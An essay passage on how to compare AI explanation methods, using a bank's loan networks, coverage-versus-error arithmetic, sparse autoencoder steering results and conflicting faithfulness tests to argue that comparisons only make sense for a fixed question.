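Once the bank has made these choices, the two extreme examples are no longer a problem. A program can answer the applicant's question by using the file of weights to run the network, but she can't answer it by reading the file, so the file fails as an explanation for her. The single recorded decision is perfectly reliable but covers only one input, which probably isn't hers.

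Methods that answer the same question over the same inputs can now be compared. If two methods both produce rules that are wrong for less than 1 per cent of the applicants they cover, and one covers 60 per cent of applicants while the other covers 40, the bank should generally prefer the first. The choice is harder if the first method is wrong for 3 per cent of the applicants it covers and the second for 1 per cent. Out of 100 applicants, the first then gives 58.2 correct explanations and 1.8 wrong ones, and the second gives 39.6 and 0.4. The first is better unless a wrong explanation does more than about 13 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The actual ratio of harm to good depends on what applicants do with the explanations, so no definition of explanation could supply it.

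Very different kinds of explanation can also be compared if they are used for the same task. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite research in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering a language model's behaviour. That is a meaningful weakness, but it doesn't show whether sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of.

Other comparisons are meaningless no matter how carefully researchers measure. Nobody can establish whether the gradient or the gradient times the input gives the "true" importance of x₁, because each is a correct answer to a different question. Averaging a method's results across unrelated questions doesn't help, because the ranking of methods would depend on how many questions of each kind the researchers included.

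Some tests require opposite results. According to Leavitt and Morcos, a heat-map method should give identical results for two networks that always produce the same outputs. By that standard, the bank's two small networks, which reach the same eight decisions by different computations, should get the same explanation. But an engineer who wants to know what each network will do with a blank application needs a different explanation for each. No method can meet both requirements on these networks, so every method would lose points on a single faithfulness score that combined them, including one that did what its user needed.
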